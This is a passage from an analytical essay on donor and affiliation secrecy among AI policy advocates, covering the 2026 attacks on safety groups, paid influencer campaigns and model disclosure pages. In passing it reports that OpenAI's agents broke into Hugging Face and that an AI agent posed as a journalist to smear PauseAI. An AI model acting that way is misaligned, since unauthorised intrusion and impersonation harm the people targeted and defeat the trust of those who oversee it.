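| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers whose incentive was disclosed exaggerated much more. Estimators trusted them a little less, moving about $2.50 further from the advice than estimators who knew nothing of the conflict, but the advice itself had risen by $4. The average guess of $18.14 happened to be almost exactly right, since the jars were worth $18.16 on average. But the individual guesses were so scattered that the typical error grew. (The fall in earnings narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, while the rise in errors met it easily.)

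Cain offers two explanations for the exaggeration. Advisers may expect the listener to discount what they say, and overstate it to compensate. They may also feel justified in exaggerating to a listener who has been warned, which Cain calls moral licensing.

The coin experiment had a weakness. Students tended to underestimate the jars' value, so a little exaggeration sometimes brought them closer to the truth. A second experiment, with 261 participants, used the sale prices of real houses in Pittsburgh, which people estimated more accurately. Each adviser stayed with the same estimator for four rounds. Advisers with an incentive to exaggerate suggested an average of $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 when they had to write the disclosure by hand. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,500. This time estimators discounted the conflicted advice significantly, but Cain still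 reports similar effects on what people earned.

Some later experiments found that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying. A sincere adviser's bias is harder to correct for, and most AI safety advocates are probably sincere.

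An official has some protection that the students in the experiments lacked, because she can ask a rival group for its view and stop inviting an adviser who misled her. The experiments compared disclosing a conflict of interest with hiding the same conflict, so they don't show that groups that choose to disclose are less honest than groups that don't. They do suggest that after a group says who funds it, the official should get a second opinion from someone with a different funder instead of trying to correct for the bias herself.

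### Could the plan survive being announced?

All of this concerns motives and accuracy. Whether an advocate's methods are legitimate is a separate question. A group can mean well, give good advice and still influence people in a way they would have a right to resent. A chip company that openly lobbies for weaker export controls to make more money is self-interested, but it doesn't deceive the people it deals with about its motive.

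Kant's publicity test assesses an action's legitimacy by whether the principle behind it could be made public. To apply the test to advocacy, an observer can write down a group's plan, including the reason for keeping something quiet, and imagine the group announcing it to the people it wants to influence. If the plan would fail because those people would refuse to cooperate, the group is relying on their ignorance.

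The philosopher John Rawls argued that the members of a just society should be able to know and accept its rules, a condition he called publicity. *Publicity in morality* (2010), by Brad Hooker, describes a related idea that Rawls traced to Kant: moral rules should be suitable for teaching openly and for justifying one's behaviour to others. This is a stricter test for powerful groups than Kant's. Leading the Future lost nothing by announcing that it would oppose unfriendly candidates, but it would find the threat much harder to justify to the voters those candidates hope to represent.

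The test gives different answers for different kinds of hiding:

- **Activity.** A think tank director who meets a minister's adviser every month could announce the practice and carry on. If the aim is to get a clause into a bill before opponents hear of it, an announcement would ruin the plan.
- **Funder.** A charity could announce that it doesn't name people who give less than $1,000, because some of them work for AI companies. A chip manufacturer could not announce that it is paying for a parents' association's advertisements anonymously so that readers will think parents paid.
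- **Position.** A campaigner who wants a ban on larger models could tell a committee that she supports a reporting rule as a useful first step. If she needs the votes of members who would oppose the rule if they knew where she hoped it would lead, her plan fails the test.
- **Affiliations.** A professor who testifies for compulsory audits could hardly announce that he was leaving out his seat on an audit company's board so that the committee would trust him more. A researcher who doesn't list her friends in the movement, but will name them if asked, could announce that without difficulty.

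The answers depend on an honest description of the plan, which has to include the purpose of the secrecy. "We respect our donors' privacy" sounds harmless, and a coalition could announce it without endangering its plan. The same coalition might also be described by the statement "We are keeping OpenAI's name out of our emails so that child-safety groups will join," but announcing that would defeat the plan.

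In a later formula, Kant also approved of principles that *need* publicity to achieve their purpose. *Publicity (I)* (2009) notes that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves this formula out. ControlAI's parliamentary statement fits it well, since a list of supporters only works if people can see it. But most useful policy work doesn't need publicity, so failing to meet this stronger standard doesn't count against a private memo.

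The test can also rule out acceptable behaviour. A safety group negotiating over a bill might ask for compulsory licences but be willing to settle for incident reporting. If it announced this, it would get incident reporting and nothing more. Hardly anyone thinks negotiators must reveal the least they would accept. The usual answer is to apply the test to the general practice of keeping a fallback secret instead of the particular plan, since everyone already knows that negotiators do this. This works as long as the group doesn't deny having a fallback when a senator asks.

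Philosophers who judge actions only by their consequences raise a deeper objection. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer criticized the publicity requirement in Hooker's theory and sided with Sidgwick on secrecy. If lobbying a minister privately would prevent a catastrophe, and disclosing it would ruin the chance, insisting on disclosure seems perverse. But outsiders still can't check whether the advocate is right, so Ngo's problem remains.

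Secrecy is harder to interpret when people would react unjustly to disclosure. The NAACP could not safely have published its membership list in Alabama, but nobody should conclude from this that it was illegitimate. An observer therefore also has to ask what the group fears. A donor who could lose her job has a far better reason for secrecy than the California children's coalition, which mainly had to fear that some of the groups it asked for support would refuse.

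## How exposure has led to backlash

Oliver Habryka argued in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023) that advocates who hide their affiliations may face a backlash later. He warned of a "McCarthy-esque immune reaction" against effective altruists in the US and UK governments. Senator Joseph McCarthy's hunt for communists in the 1950s ruined many careers on thin evidence.

Habryka expected officials to eventually notice that a close-knit group with a strong ideology had gained a lot of power. Because its members had concealed their connections, nobody outside would know who belonged to it or where they worked. Officials would then suspect everyone near it, since "paranoia is really the only option". He also thought people caught hiding their ties would find it extremely hard to regain trust.

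Soon after Politico published its stories about the Horizon fellowship, Olivia J thought they had hardly hindered anyone's work so far. A much more hostile reaction came in 2026.

### A request for a federal investigation

On 21 July 2026, Representative Lance Gooden and five fellow Republicans asked the acting Attorney General, Todd Blanche, to investigate foreign influence on American AI policy. In their letter (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026), they asked whether groups campaigning on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), and whether nonprofits were obscuring foreign influence.

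The members relied on published material, including two reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an OpenAI post about Chinese influence operations, and several Fox News stories. They named Neville Roy Singham, whom they called a "China-based tycoon", and said that his network of left-wing nonprofits was influencing the American debate about AI. One of the stories, published three weeks before the letter, reported that the Justice Department had already opened a grand jury investigation into his funding of such groups, so the letter added pressure to a reported inquiry.

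Gooden and his colleagues didn't name any AI safety group. One of their complaints, that Chinese and Russian state media were attacking American export controls, doesn't fit such groups, because many safety advocates support those controls. The request is still broad enough to cover a safety charity with a foreign donor. But it is weak evidence for Habryka's prediction, because it came from worries about China and about opposition to data centres, not from the discovery of a hidden network of effective altruists.

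### The September attacks

Attacks on the safety groups themselves surged after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He said that it and its competitors weren't developing AI responsibly, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. The leaders of several AI companies then called for slower development and new federal laws. President Trump responded that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*.

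Other officials singled out effective altruism. A Pentagon account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

On 17 September the Washington Examiner joined in with *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), which alleged that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warned about AI. Some of this funding was already public. Ten months earlier, the newspaper's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* had reported on the donors of Tarbell, which supports journalists covering AI. It said, for example, that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given Tarbell between $100,000 and $1 million. Tarbell also publishes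 a list of its donors.

The word "allies" is broad. An early investor in Anthropic who later funds a safety charity is an ally in some sense, but that doesn't show that Anthropic has any say over the charity. Some safety groups are openly hostile to the company. In November the Center for AI Safety signed a statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and announced it under the title *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). One group's hostility doesn't prove that the others are independent, but it makes the idea of a single Anthropic front hard to believe.

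The Washington Examiner had a stronger complaint about the Secure AI Project, which, like Encode, promotes AI laws in the states. Its article on both groups, *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*, noted that the Secure AI Project doesn't publicly disclose its donors and that its leader had spent seven years at Open Philanthropy. Encode replied that it was nonpartisan, and the Secure AI Project said it was proud to support legislators of both parties, but a Republican legislator can't learn from either point who is paying for the advice.

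Four days after Crozier's article, the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against online censorship, attacked the people who test AI models for danger. In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), it compared them to the "censorship industry" that it believes grew up around social media. The Foundation objected that the chief executive of METR, which evaluates advanced models, had advocated open borders, and that METR worked with RAND, which gets more than half of its money from the federal government.

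The Foundation also criticised Aviv Ovadya, who had advised OpenAI on a programme for public participation in AI rules. In 2021 Ovadya suggested ways for Facebook to handle Donald Trump's account, such as delaying his posts by seven days. The Foundation called this a model of political censorship, though it also described the suggestions as alternatives to simply banning or restoring the account.

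The Foundation got most of its facts about Ovadya from material that Ovadya and OpenAI had published themselves. Ovadya had put the Facebook proposals on his own blog, and OpenAI had announced his advisory role in May 2023. In its most serious argument, the Foundation pointed out that people who define what counts as dangerous AI were also proposing to become its official referees, and would gain power if governments agreed. This argument is very close to Ngo's worry about structural power-seeking, and it would still apply if METR published every detail of its finances.

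### Who was posting

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, one of the watchdogs that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, tried to find out who was behind the September attacks. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on Twitter (now X) and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He published the results on 25 September as *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) in Model Republic, the Midas Project's investigative publication.

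Johnston sorted the posts into nine lines of attack and tracked how often each appeared. One was that effective altruism is a "doomer cult". Others linked AI safety to the "woke left", criticised METR, or argued that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. Versions of these arguments had long existed, but each spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation.

Many of the busiest accounts belonged to organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House, and the *All-In* podcast, which Trump's AI adviser David Sacks co-hosts. But commentators with no known ties to the industry also posted heavily, Johnston found, as did a few people on the left who dismiss fears about AI as industry hype. He concluded that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the attacks "to a large extent", but conceded that well-funded groups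 were working hard to publicise AI risk and deserved scepticism too.

The analysis shows that industry-linked accounts took part, but it is much weaker evidence that they caused the backlash. A search for hostile phrases selects for hostile accounts, so it can't show how typical they are of everyone who disliked Coxon's message. The spikes are also hard to interpret because Coxon's posts got 173 million views, which probably increased posts of every kind about AI safety that week. An investor who attacks regulation under his own name isn't hiding anything, and people can react to the same news on the same day without coordinating.

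Johnston wasn't a neutral observer, since the Midas Project campaigns against the practices of AI companies and belongs to the side under attack. But the posts are public, so a critic could check some of his work by repeating the search. His analysis would have been more useful for testing Habryka's prediction if he had recorded which posts relied on newly exposed facts and which repeated things that had been public for years.

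### Innovation Council Action

Johnston's list included Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) that wants less AI regulation. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, leads it. When the group launched in March 2026, Sacks endorsed it, and it promised to spend $100 million on the midterms.

Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record, as of June, of the group spending on federal elections or giving to other political committees. One of the group's officers filed to dissolve it on 29 April but revoked the filing 11 minutes later. The next day, the same officer closed a committee called Innovation Council PAC. A YouTube video the group released in April had 15 views. A spokesperson replied that earlier reports of the group's spending and structure were still accurate and had never concerned the closed committee.

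The group's donors remain unknown, and it doesn't have to disclose even how much it has raised until it files its annual tax return. Hashim (2026) reported in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* that a company filing in Utah revealed the group's three directors, two of whom are senior executives at Craft Ventures, the investment firm Sacks founded. Craft said that it was neither a donor nor involved, and that its employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. The overlap makes Sacks's endorsement look less independent, but it doesn't identify the group's donors.

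In late October, the group's director of government affairs registered as a lobbyist, but the lobbying reports probably won't name its donors either. Johnston found that accounts in this network had accused safety advocates of running a "bought-and-paid-for influence campaign". People can check that charge against Tarbell, which publishes its donors, but not against Innovation Council Action.

### Would opponents have attacked anyway?

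Opponents of AI regulation had good reason to attack its supporters in September 2026 whether or not anyone had hidden anything. The timing of the attacks fits this explanation well. Sacks was already complaining about the movement's "propaganda money" in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The attacks peaked when regulation suddenly looked more likely, although most of the facts behind them had been public for months or years.

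In 2023, Politico told a wide audience about connections that few people in Washington had known of, yet the Horizon fellowship kept growing afterwards. In September 2026 there was much less to reveal, but the reaction was far stronger. The comparison is imperfect because Congress was also discussing AI licences in 2023, and a different president was in office. Habryka could also answer that suspicion takes years to build. But if exposure alone were enough to set off a purge, it would probably have done so in 2023.

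Some attacks also went far beyond what secrecy could explain. In June 2026 the New York Post publicised a report by the Bull Moose Project, which put past spending by a donor network around Coefficient Giving at $5.9 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the Post's story deceptive. According to the story's own figures, about $611 million, roughly a tenth of the total, went to candidates, dark money groups and AI safety organisations.

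Still, hostility to regulation doesn't explain every critic. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, wrote that he had taken Coxon's story more or less at face value until his son looked into it. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Goertzel described Coxon as a long-time believer in AI doom whose network had helped stage the resignation. He accepted that Coxon's fears seemed sincere, but learning about connections that the first news reports had left out changed his mind about the story, roughly as Habryka had predicted. Goertzel was already writing about what he considered ridiculous claims in AI, though, so he may not have needed much persuading.

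Criticism from allies is better evidence that secrecy itself bothers people. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised Public First Action for hiding its donors. Transformer's publisher, Tarbell, gets money from donors worried about AI, so Transformer had no obvious reason to embarrass the safety side.

Advocates could also provoke a backlash just by spending a lot of money. Leicht warned in July 2026 that safety donors might overextend themselves in politics and invite a "forceful backlash". If the spending itself is the main cause of backlash, disclosing every donor would do little to prevent it and might make the total look more alarming.

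The threat of regulation probably explains most of what happened in September, especially the timing. Undisclosed ties seem to have had a smaller effect, giving opponents better material and making a few less committed people suspicious. Habryka was more accurate about the form of the reaction than about its cause. Critics did describe a hidden ideological network and treat very different organisations as parts of it, but most of them already disagreed with those organisations about regulation.

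### Were open groups spared?

When Transformer asked for comment on an article about an industry-backed nonprofit, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, replied by accusing Transformer's funders of "an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI". Transformer printed the statement in the article, *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, with a link to its own full list of donors.

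In February 2026, PauseAI received an email from Michael Chen, a purported journalist writing about "escalating anti-AI radicalism". According to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, Chen was an AI agent. PauseAI relied on an investigation by Model Republic, which found that the ownership of Chen's news site appeared to trace back to OpenAI.

These cases don't help much in choosing between the explanations. Opponents of regulation would attack open groups because of the policies those groups support. If Habryka is right, frightened officials would attack them too, because they couldn't tell which groups were hiding something. Under either explanation, a group that discloses its donors can't expect critics to leave it alone.

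But openness changes what critics can say. Leamer could call Transformer's donors ideological, and readers could check the list and decide whether that mattered. The Secure AI Project had no public donor list, so the coverage was partly about the missing names.

### What the attacks cost

The attacks don't seem to have made the public less worried about AI. Forlini observed that hostility to AI had apparently grown since the administration began its campaign. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Hashim and colleagues cited another poll in which 60% of the electorate thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. But neither poll asked about safety groups, and voters who fear AI can still distrust a charity that warns about it.

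Safety groups also kept their donors. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that Leading the Future received no new donations from July to September, while safety super PACs had become a major source of money. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, calculated that committees favouring tighter rules had outspent their opponents by election day. The results gave no sign that the attacks had cost the side favouring tighter rules any votes, but the national swing to the Democrats makes that hard to judge, and most voters had probably never heard of effective altruism.

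Access is harder to measure, because an office that stops returning an advocate's calls doesn't announce it. One appointment suggests how exposure to political attack could affect it. In October a new federal body called the Super Intelligence Force put Emil Michael in charge of setting up a system for reporting AI incidents. Many safety groups want such a system, but to influence its design they may now have to persuade an official who has called effective altruism's ideology dangerous. It would be unfair to blame that entirely on secrecy, since Michael might dislike a fully transparent movement just as much.

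None of this amounts to McCarthyism so far. The Gooden letter came closest because its signatories asked prosecutors to act, but they had other targets.

### When journalists expose the industry

AI companies and their allies have also faced plenty of exposure. In spring 2026, WIRED reported that Build American AI was paying social media influencers. One influencer told her 412,000 Instagram followers that it was important to "invest in American AI" and labelled the post as an advertisement, but didn't disclose whom it was for, according to a WIRED extract that Tech Oversight (2026) republished. Obsolete reported that a marketing agency working for Build American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat.

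Other campaigns were harder to trace. More than a dozen conservative accounts attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill on chip exports, within 27 hours. The posts were almost identical, and two contained the same typo. Model Republic published this evidence and suspected that a public relations firm had organised the posts. Techdirt's *Right Wing Influencers Caught Copy Pasting Identical Rants Against New AI Regulations* spread the story. Exposure doesn't seem to have deterred anyone, as weeks later Johnston's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* described what looked like the same method used against a Florida bill on data centres.

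The largest case came to light in November, when Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers who had probably received money, over more than a year, to promote articles favourable to the AI industry. Most of their posts didn't mention payment. One post named Build American AI as its sponsor, and other campaigns were linked to Innovation Council Action. The technology site Cybernews covered the findings the next day in Radauskas (2026), *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*.

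A week earlier, Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* had found foreign influence on this side too. It traced a network of accounts to an Israeli influence operation. The accounts supported Nvidia and attacked export controls. If Gooden and his colleagues want to know who is secretly shaping the debate over chip exports, these accounts are at least as relevant as a safety charity's foreign donor.

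The reaction to these stories about the industry came mostly from journalists and watchdog groups, many of whom already wanted tighter rules, whereas the President and the Pentagon criticized safety advocates. The industry's methods were, if anything, more deceptive, since the influencers' followers could not know that a post was part of a paid campaign. If backlash depended mainly on how much a group had hidden, the industry should have faced at least as much of it. It did not, which suggests that the response depends heavily on whether the people in power agree with the exposed group.

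Leading the Future's donors had reasons to hold back that were unrelated to these stories, so its lack of new donations isn't clear evidence of backlash. Hashim and Irwin stressed that the group was facing voters who wanted AI regulation, and that would have made it a poor investment even if nobody had written about influencers.

### The secrets nobody found

All of these cases involve secrets that came out or facts that were never secret, so they don't show how often concealment leads to backlash. Suppose 40 groups hide their main funder, journalists expose five of them, and four of those five suffer a serious backlash. Someone who studied only the exposed groups would conclude that concealment leads to backlash 80% of the time. The true rate would be 10%, or 4 out of 40, because the other 35 groups kept their secret.

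The exposed groups probably aren't typical. Reporters and opponents look hardest at organisations that are already controversial, so some of these groups might have been attacked even if they had published everything. A think tank with a hidden funder and no enemies may never be exposed, and so never be counted. The cases of 2026 therefore can't show that secrecy usually fails, or that it is usually a bad choice for the group keeping the secret.

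They also understate the harm to other groups in the movement. Outsiders hold one group's secrecy against the others, so the secretive group bears only part of the harm and has less reason to disclose than would be best for the movement as a whole.

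## Disclosure practices for advocates and funders

An advocacy group can publish much more about itself than the law requires. Officials would mostly want to know who funds it, what those funders own, whom it meets, which bills it supports, what text it has given them, and how it handles its staff's outside ties. Publishing any of this has drawbacks for the group, and sometimes the group has a good reason not to.

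### Funders and their shares of the budget

If a group discloses its funders' names and the amounts they gave, an official can check whether one funder dominates the group and whether several groups that agree with each other share a funder. Names alone don't show whether one funder dominates. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists Coefficient Giving, the Omidyar Network and several individuals as supporters, and rules out money from for-profit corporations and non-US entities, but gives no amounts. On the funder's side, Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation general support* records one amount, $3 million over two years, but a reader still can't work out what share of the group's budget that was.

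Epoch AI's *Funders* is much more informative. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists donations of $70,000 or more with dates and, in nearly all cases, amounts. Coefficient Giving supplied about $47.8 million of the $50.1 million listed since 2022. Its share of Epoch's total income is lower, because the list omits small donors and gives no amounts for paid work. Epoch also names AI companies it has worked with, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and describes the work.

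Other groups vary in what they disclose on their websites. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, has an outside firm audit its accounts every year and links to its tax return and its entry in the EU register. The research group FAR.AI posts its tax returns for 2022 to 2024 in *We are committed to transparency*, along with a policy of charging AI developers for its services to avoid subsidising them. PauseAI points readers to a page showing who donated and how much. The Collective Intelligence Project says in *Funding partnerships* that it works with AI labs but takes no money from commercial partnerships.

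Transparify rated think tanks on how openly they reported their funding, and its scale, described in LSE (2017), can be used to compare such pages. A five-star group reveals its donors, how much each gave and what for, while a group with no stars keeps all its donors secret. Transparify ranked "deceptive" groups even lower because they appear to disclose a lot but hide major donors who might embarrass them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's page would get about two stars, the rating for groups that list most of their donors with little or no financial information.

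Transparify (2016) let groups list a few donors as anonymous if they disclosed the sources of more than 85% of their money. The example charity could meet that condition by naming only the foundation that supplies 90% of its money. The other $400,000 could all come from one AI company without readers knowing.

A dollar threshold closes this gap. The think tank Niskanen Center (2026) publishes a monthly list of everyone who gives at least $10,000, with dates, amounts and the department that gets the money. Donors can remain anonymous, but their gifts are still listed and the centre knows who they are. But *Niskanen Funders March 2026* (2026) includes an anonymous $500,000 for "c4", presumably the centre's 501(c)(4) arm. A donor's name matters more there than almost anywhere else, because a 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit.

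Ratings seem to encourage think tanks to disclose their funders. According to *Promoting transparency among nonprofit organizations*, Transparify persuaded dozens of think tanks in 47 countries to do so by rating them and contacting them directly. Some might have done so anyway. The latest round on Transparify's *Featured Five-Star Transparency* is from 2018, when 95 think tanks were broadly or highly transparent. Many AI policy groups were founded after that. In *The Ratings*, Who Funds You? rates British think tanks and publishes its method, so anyone could use it to rate AI groups.

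A donor list takes little time to produce because the group's accountant already has the information. The main drawback is losing donors who want privacy. This can justify leaving out a small donor at risk, but rarely a dominant foundation.

### What the funders own

A funder with shares in AI companies may gain or lose money from the rules its grantees propose. This is becoming more important. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. It predicts that Coefficient Giving will be one of the two main channels for the new giving.

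OpenAI has already hired Redwood Research, a group that Coefficient funds. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood was one of two outside organisations OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. If OpenAI shareholders later give through Coefficient, some of Redwood's money could come from people whose wealth depends on the company it investigated. That wouldn't make Redwood's findings wrong, but readers would want to know about the funding.

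Funders would have to ask their donors about investments, which change over time. It seems enough to disclose any stake above, say, $1 million in a company affected by the group's work, without the exact value. Groups can also have their own investments. Epoch says it puts part of its funds into semiconductor and AI stocks, but doesn't say how much or in which companies.

### What a funder's own database shows

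Coefficient Giving lists most of its grants in public databases, usually within a few months. Its *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says the databases include the "vast majority" of grants, with rare exceptions for safety, privacy, or work that publicity would make much less effective. The entries have become less detailed because in mid-2025 Coefficient stopped writing a summary page for most grants.

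Open Philanthropy's older policy, *Our process for publishing grant pages*, stated the exceptions more bluntly. Some grantees lived in countries whose governments targeted people running charitable projects. Others worked on contentious political issues, where publishing a grant could "help their opponents prepare to counter them". The first reason is hard to fault, but the second could justify hiding almost any lobbying grant, and those are the grants the public most needs to see.

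Outsiders cannot tell how often Coefficient uses these exceptions. *AI safety funder bulletin* found 226 public AI safety grants for 2025, worth about $400 million, but no total for unpublished grants. Coefficient could remove much of the doubt by publishing the number and combined value of its unpublished grants in each field. These totals would rarely identify anyone.

### Meetings, bills and drafts

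Publishing a list of meetings shows readers who gets access and lets them compare the meetings with later changes to a bill. It also takes staff time and lets rivals see which offices a group is courting. Disclosure can harm the official too, so a Senate aide exploring a bill that party leaders dislike may refuse to meet a group that will publish the aide's name a week later. A group can protect the aide by naming only the office, or by waiting to publish the meeting until the bill is public.

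A list of the bills a group supports or opposes is easier to produce than a federal filing and more informative. cainhillier's *Feeling the Elephant* quotes a filing that puts artificial intelligence in one entry with cloud computing, supply chains, privacy and government surveillance. One sentence per bill would be much clearer. A group may reasonably keep its fallback position in a negotiation private, but it has little excuse for hiding whether it supports or opposes a bill.

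Publishing drafts lets anyone compare an advocate's wording with the final law. Opponents will then say that lobbyists wrote the bill, and sometimes they will be right. Unfinished work deserves privacy while colleagues are still correcting it, but hardly after it reaches congressional staff, as Jeff Alstott's licensing proposal did. Dangerous technical content is a better reason to delay publication for longer. A memo on how a model helped someone design a pathogen should probably never be published in full, though its author could publish the recommendations and say that some details have been left out.

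### Staff ties and conflict rules

*Relationship Disclosures* (2013, last updated in May 2025), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, shows how detailed a group's disclosures can be. It states that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on GiveWell's board, and that the heads of two charities GiveWell funds sit on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. Amodei takes no part in GiveWell board decisions about those two people or their organisations. The page even lists a former employee's rental of an apartment from a grantee's board member.

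Coefficient Giving publishes its conflict-of-interest rules but not the conflicts themselves, so outsiders can judge whether the rules are sensible but can't check whether anyone follows them. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that could affect their work, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team can then recommend an independent reviewer or take the person off the grant.

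Publishing every personal relationship would be intrusive and could expose a partner who never chose public life. A group can usually describe a relationship without naming the person ("one analyst's spouse works at OpenAI") and say how it handled any conflict of interest. It has almost no reason to keep its conflict-of-interest rules secret.

A group can also limit its dependence on a funder. GiveWell (2017) caps support from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures at 20% of its operating expenses. The example charity would have to shrink drastically to do the same. Its other donors give $400,000, which would need to cover at least 80% of its spending, so its budget could not exceed $500,000. Disclosure is more realistic for most safety groups.

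### Congress's witness form

Witnesses at US House hearings complete a "Truth in Testimony" disclosure form. According to a copy posted by House Science Committee Democrats, they must disclose federal grants and contracts and foreign government payments from the past 36 months if these relate to the hearing. Since 2021, witnesses have also had to disclose whether they are a fiduciary, such as a director, of any entity with a financial interest in the subject (Responsible Statecraft, 2021). A professor who testifies for compulsory audits while sitting on an audit company's board would have to disclose that position.

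The form doesn't cover most of the money in AI policy. A witness from the example charity wouldn't have to disclose money from its foundation, because the foundation is neither a federal agency nor a foreign government. A think tank witness wouldn't have to disclose money from Google either.

Compliance has also been poor. POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* looked for forms from 2016 to 2018 and found none public for about 77% of the Armed Services Committee's non-governmental witnesses. The committee said it hadn't posted all the forms it had received. Witnesses can avoid disclosing their employer's funding by testifying in a "personal capacity". Responsible Statecraft's *How corporate, foreign influence creeps into Congress* found that 90 of 137 think tank witnesses had done so since 2021, and noted that the Senate had no such form.

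Committees get more useful disclosures when they ask specific questions. The Armed Services Committee asks witnesses about funding from weapons manufacturers, and in response a Hudson Institute witness on military drones named Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics. A committee holding hearings on AI could ask about funding from AI companies and their large shareholders.

### A model disclosure

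The example charity could publish a page like this one, in which all the details are invented.

> Our budget this year is $4 million. The Larkmoor Foundation chose to give us $3.6 million (90%) through a donor-advised fund. Two other donors give $250,000 between them [names and amounts], an AI company employee gives $50,000 anonymously, and about 140 people give the remaining $100,000. Larkmoor's founder owns more than $1 million of Anthropic shares. Larkmoor has no seat on our board and doesn't approve our work, and we could operate for nine months without its money. From July to September 2026, we spent $30,000 on lobbying and met officials 12 times, including seven meetings with Senate offices, three with House offices and two with the Commerce Department [offices, dates and subjects]. We support the incident reporting bill, and in that period we gave two offices wording for its definition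 of "incident" [link]. We would also like compulsory licences for the most capable models, which aren't in the bill. Our director worked at Larkmoor until 2024. One analyst's spouse works at OpenAI, so the analyst doesn't work on anything specific to that company. We have left out one donor's name and, at its request, one Senate office's name. We will answer officials' questions about anything else in this disclosure.

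The funding entry gives percentages so readers don't have to calculate them, and names both the foundation that made the decision and the route the money took. Naming both matters because Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* explains that it typically recommends grants to donor-advised funds at another foundation instead of paying grantees directly. The anonymous $50,000 is 1.25% of the budget, too little to steer the charity, and readers still learn that it comes from inside the industry.

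Larkmoor's shares are a reason for an official to be a little more careful when the charity praises Anthropic or criticises its rivals. The charity's nine months of reserves show how free it is to annoy its main funder. A charity that would close within six weeks of losing its funding has more reason to be timid, even if the foundation never interferes.

Opponents can quote the charity's admission that it wants licences, but a senator who backs the reporting bill can't later complain that the charity hid what it hoped the bill would lead to. Readers can use the disclosed meetings and draft wording to see where the charity tried to have influence and to compare the result with what it asked for.

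The director's old job at Larkmoor is the most important staff tie, because a former employee may share the foundation's outlook without receiving instructions from it. The last entry states what is missing so that readers don't assume the list is complete. The charity already needs most of this information for its accounts and lobbying report, so updating it would probably take a day or two each quarter.

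A company can fill in the same page, but it has customers and investors instead of donors, so it is more useful to list the groups it pays, including think tanks, trade associations, coalitions and influencers.

### Judging a group that publishes little

An outsider can learn a lot about a secretive group by asking it a direct question, preferably one whose answer someone else can confirm. A senator could ask Americans for Responsible Innovation how much Coefficient Giving has given it and compare the answer with the funder's records, or ask OpenAI which child-safety coalitions it funds. When Transformer asked Public First Action about its donors, the group declined to comment as a general policy.

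A group that asks other people to conceal things deserves more suspicion than one that merely keeps quiet. Asking a reviewer not to circulate a draft for two weeks is normal, but asking friends to play down a friendship, or an influencer to leave out who is paying, is not. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) accuses two super PACs in the Leading the Future network, which names its donors, of paying for goods and services through shell companies set up to hide how the PACs spend their money.

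Comparing what a group tells different audiences also helps. An advocate who believes in both risks can honestly talk about hospital hacking in one office and extinction in another. It becomes a problem when one audience would feel cheated on hearing what the other was told. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video advertising campaigns and found that both AI networks tailored their messages about Trump to the audience, which should embarrass them both.

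The comparison also works for companies. If a company tells investors that its next model will do the work of thousands of engineers, and tells legislators that a safety test would be an impossible burden on its small staff, at least one audience is getting a distorted picture. Public First Action accuses Leading the Future of publicly asking for a federal standard while privately fighting any regulation. Public First Action's own website lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, but the group won't say who funds it.

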